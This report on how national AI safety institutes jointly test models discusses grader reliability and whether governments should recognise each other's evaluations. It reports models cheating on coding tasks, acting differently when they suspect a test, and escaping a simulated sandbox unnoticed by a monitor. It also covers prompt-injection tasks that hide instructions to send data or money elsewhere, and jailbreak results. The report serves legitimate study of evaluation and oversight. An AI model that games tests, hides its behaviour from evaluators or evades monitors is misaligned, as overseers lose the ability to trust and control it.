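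Another AI model graded the answers, and people at the institutes then checked the grades in the languages they knew. According to the human grades, the safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, but within about 10–15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaking was weakest.

The automated grades had looked fairly similar across languages, but the human reviewers found errors in them, especially in languages with less training data, such as Telugu and Farsi. In Cantonese, Malay and several other languages, the reviewers saw that the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions anyway. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which would sound rude. A grader that checks for an English-style "no" could misjudge both kinds of answer.

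Britain also led a cybersecurity test of Mistral Large, using 40 hacking tasks and about 13,000 prompts from a French test set, each repeated ten times. This time the institutes agreed on their prompts beforehand and used the same software, which made the results quicker to review.

This testing did not certify either model. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) warns against treating the results as evidence that a system is unsafe or fit for release. The main multilingual results came from a single run in each language, and for most languages only a few people checked the grades.

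### July 2025: agents

The third exercise tested agents, which are models that use tools such as email or a web browser to carry out multi-step tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two unnamed models each received 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The tools were simulated, so the models' actions had no real consequences.

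Some tasks were plainly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. In others, the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained hidden instructions to send private data or money elsewhere. The remaining tasks were harmless requests with a trap, such as a password in one of the posts on a list the agent was asked to publish.

| | Model A (larger, not downloadable) | Model B (smaller, downloadable) |
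|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 46% | 23% |
| Worst language | 33% | 14% |
| Best language | 57% | 35% |

The two models' combined pass rate in English was about 40%, slightly higher than in the other languages overall but no higher in some categories. The rate reached 60–70% for a few combinations of model and risk, compared with a best result of about 99% in the February conversations.

A failed task did not always mean that the agent did harm. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless request outright or, on the tasks with a trap, if it couldn't work the tools. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the harmless tasks. A regulator who wanted to know how often an agent leaks passwords would need to separate those failures from the harmful ones. The tasks and models also differed from February's, so the fall from 99% doesn't measure how much more dangerous a model becomes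 when it gets tools.

With 156 tasks, chance alone could move a pass rate near 40% by about eight points in either direction. Translation added more noise. The teams had to translate parts of the tools' code as well as the tasks, and a tool could fail if they changed a name in one place but not another.

The automated graders did worse on agent tasks than on conversations. On average, one disagreed with the human graders on whether the agent had passed in 23% of tasks, and the other in 28%. They were usually too lenient. For example, when an agent was told to move money from stolen accounts to a personal one, they classed the request as harmless. If the better grader had been too lenient every time it disagreed, a true pass rate of 40% would have appeared as 63%. In Mandarin, though, both were stricter than the human graders, so a regulator can't fix the problem by subtracting the same amount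 from the pass rate in every language.

### Which settings changed the scores

Britain led the cybersecurity part of the July exercise, in which the British, Australian and EU teams gave two downloadable models 119 hacking tasks and then changed one setting at a time. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that doubling the text limit for each attempt, from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (words or pieces of words), produced almost no extra successes. Removing a single tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference either.

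Temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, affected the performance of one of the two models. UK AISI's summary says Model F got worse at higher temperatures, while Seah and colleagues say Model E did. Someone presumably swapped the labels, but a foreign regulator who read only one of the documents might adjust the test for the wrong model.

The number of attempts mattered more. In the easier set of 79 tasks, one model solved 45 tasks on some but not all of its ten attempts, and the second model did so on 39. A tester who gave each model one attempt would have underestimated what an attacker could do by trying again. Faults in the test environment, such as missing files, also affected 13–40% of the tasks that the models failed. These faults may have lowered the scores, although the tasks were still possible to solve.

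Arithmetic scores in the 2024 tests changed because of details that nobody had thought important, while large changes to the settings in 2025 often had no effect. Testers therefore can't reliably predict which settings will matter. A regulator receiving foreign results needs the full transcripts and settings, and should rerun a sample of the tasks before relying on the other results.

### What the institutes agree on

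In February 2026 the network published eight points of agreement, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

1. decide what an evaluation is for before designing it;
2. report their methods fully enough for others to repeat it;
3. choose settings to suit the purpose, whether that is the model's best performance or its ordinary use;
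4. check the quality of the results, for example by reading transcripts;
5. describe each evaluation separately;
6. make the main findings understandable to non-specialists;
7. give the uncertainty and make tests resemble real use;
8. consider different languages and cultures.

The members had not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how what it measures could cause harm, what to test first when money and staff are short, how much to publish, how flexible report templates should be, or how to test a whole AI system instead of the model inside it.

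The last question matters most for licensing, because people use models as part of larger systems. A bank's chatbot, for example, may combine a general-purpose model with the bank's own instructions, customer records and filters. A foreign test of the model alone covers only one of those parts.

The network then turned to guidance, and at a meeting in Seoul in July 2026 it presented its first document on best practice, aimed at independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) mentions no fourth joint exercise, but says that members plan more work on testing agents. France's institute advised evaluators to decide before testing which results would change the next step, and regulators could use this advice too. A licensing authority that can't say which results would change its next step has little reason to ask for a foreign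 evaluation.

### Joint tests before release

The network's exercises used models that were already public, but a licensing decision would need results before release. In late 2024 the American and British institutes worked together on pre-release tests of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and then of OpenAI's o1. They shared findings but ran separate, complementary tests. Together they tested more than either could have alone, but this gave less information about whether one institute would have reproduced the other's results.

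More such tests may follow. In October 2026 Britain and Canada agreed to explore coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). If those evaluations go ahead, the two institutes should run at least some of the same tests without seeing each other's scores. They would then learn how much their results differ on a new model, since the arithmetic test covered only an old one.

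### What a result depends on

Developers replace models quickly. Anthropic published the safety tests of Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and about ten weeks later users had Fable 5.2. A researcher writing as peralice gave both models a programming task that tempted them to cheat. Fable 5.1 took a forbidden shortcut in 57% of runs and Fable 5.2 in 34%. A regulator who applied the Fable 5.1 result to Fable 5.2 would have been too pessimistic, but the next update could just as well make cheating more common.

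Even a single version of a model can come with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model. Fable is for general use and blocks more requests about biology and hacking, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to vetted users. If a foreign institute finds that Mythos 5.1 can help with a cyberattack, that shows what the underlying model can do, but not what an ordinary customer could get from Fable. A good result for Fable is also little evidence of how dangerous the model would be if someone stole it and removed the safeguards.

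A company that builds a product on the model usually adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the user doesn't see. The 2024 reading test showed that different instructions can change a score by more than nine points. An official who receives a foreign evaluation should compare the instructions, tools and filters used in the test with those in the local product, much as Brazil's health regulator compares the specifications of two medical devices.

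Institutes will always keep some test questions secret, partly because a developer could train a model to answer them and partly because a good test of bioweapons knowledge could help someone build a weapon. Canada's institute argues for publishing the purpose and method of such tests and withholding the dangerous details. That is a reasonable compromise for the public, but a receiving authority needs more information. It could send a few experts with security clearance to inspect the questions at the foreign institute, or write its own secret questions to the same specification.

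The institutes also depend on developers for access. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI can't compel a company to share a model and relies on goodwill. The US government can influence that goodwill. In October, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), a Reuters story citing the Telegraph, reported that the Trump administration had asked American developers not to give Britain new models before release, but had since reversed the request. A country that based its licensing on British tests could have lost its evidence because of a third country's decision.

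### Models that suspect a test

Repeating a test in ten countries adds little evidence of safety if the model behaves well only when it detects signs of a test. All ten testers could get the same clean result, as laboratories did with Volkswagen diesel cars whose software cut emissions during testing.

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) reports that several properties that let people oversee AI agents are weakening. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

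The 96% figure counts how often the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not it then behaved differently. Anthropic's own audits of Mythos 5.2 come closer to measuring changes in behaviour. Another AI model scored evidence from Mythos 5.2's internal workings and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or by how much.

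A small experiment suggests that telling a model it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to the programming task, telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took the shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while for Fable 5.1 it fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result tentative because the work took only a couple of days and used one artificial task. But any institute could easily copy the method by running a test with and without such a line and reporting both scores. If the scores differed greatly, a foreign regulator would have reason not to rely on the lower one.

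More realistic tests can also help. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The models were barely better than chance at telling the tests from real use. That was encouraging, but the newest model tested was an early version of one from late 2025, and Mythos 5.2 may be much better at spotting a simulation. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warns that this ability could undermine the evidence from evaluations.

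Regulators could also use records of what a model does once people are using it, since those show its behaviour outside a test. They would still need a way to detect misbehaviour in the records, which is also getting harder. UK AISI had models try to escape from a simulated sandbox, a restricted environment meant to contain them, while an automated monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. UK AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the figure doesn't describe the product customers use.

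### What legal use a foreign evaluation has

Foreign evaluations have their clearest legal use in the EU. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. The code asks them to also have qualified independent evaluators test these models unless, for example, a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

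The code's criteria for outside evaluators concern expertise, security and confidentiality, not nationality, so a developer could in principle use an evaluation by Singapore's institute as part of its evidence. The AI Office would then be accepting Singapore's data, but it would not have to agree with Singapore's conclusions, and it can evaluate a model itself.

In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose how involved outside evaluators were in assessing catastrophic risks, but no federal law requires evaluation before release. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals in Congress, none of which had become law by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an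 advanced model.

If Congress passed such a law, other governments would for the first time have an American decision on these models to consider recognising. They would also have to check what the regulator had approved, because an approval of Fable for American customers might depend on filters that work well in English and on a promise to report incidents to Washington. The final law and the regulator's rules would determine whether American officials could count a British evaluation towards their own decision.

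Any regulator can already use a foreign evaluation as a warning. If UK AISI finds a jailbreak, officials in Nairobi can try it the same day on the version sold in Kenya. They don't need to trust the British testers, because they can see for themselves whether the jailbreak works. If the British testers find no jailbreak, their report is much weaker evidence, and its value depends on how long they searched and in which languages.

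### Should governments recognise each other's evaluations?

Developers and small countries would both gain if governments accepted each other's test results. If ten institutes each tested a new model for two weeks, one after another, testing would take 20 weeks, about twice as long as Anthropic took to replace Fable 5.1. Testing at the same time would be faster, but each institute would still need specialists in biology and hacking, whom few governments can afford.

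*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposes an international organisation that would certify countries' systems of AI regulation instead of individual companies or models. Countries would then ban imports of products that depended on AI from places without a certificate. The FDA and the EU assessed each other's drug inspectorates in a similar way, but those inspectorates had decades of practice to assess, and most AI institutes have made no regulatory decisions. For now, a certificate would reflect a country's laws more than how well it applies them.

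Existing agreements are more modest. In May 2026, UK AISI and its Australian counterpart agreed to share research findings and work on good evaluation practice. Such sharing is the right place to start because it lets each institute look for faults in the other's work before a licence depends on it.

Some objections concern sovereignty. The American institute's parent agency, NIST (2026), says it will continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. That is normal for a government agency, but most of the leading developers are American, and a foreign regulator can't assume that an institute will be as strict with its own country's companies as with their competitors. In 2025 the same institute reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. Other governments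 can check the DeepSeek figure themselves because the model is downloadable, but they can't test an unreleased American model unless its developer lets them.

Security concerns also limit how far countries can recognise each other's test results. An institute that shares a full bioweapons evaluation with nine others has to trust the computers and staff of all nine. Medicines regulators already exchange secret information under written confidentiality agreements, and institutes could do something similar in small groups. A country outside the group would have only a summary, which may be enough to prompt questions but not to justify recognising a result.

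Differences in values are harder to resolve because they affect what counts as a pass. During the July 2025 exercise, graders were unsure whether an agent is acting unsafely if it unblocks a website, or if it sends a patient's details to a doctor with the name included. A government that censors the internet would grade the same unblocking differently from one that doesn't. Chinese rules require chatbots to uphold "core socialist values", and a high score on that requirement would not be evidence of safety in Canada.

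The disagreement in these cases is only over how to grade what the agent did. An agreement between institutes could therefore cover the transcripts, settings and counts of each kind of behaviour, while each country applies its own pass mark.
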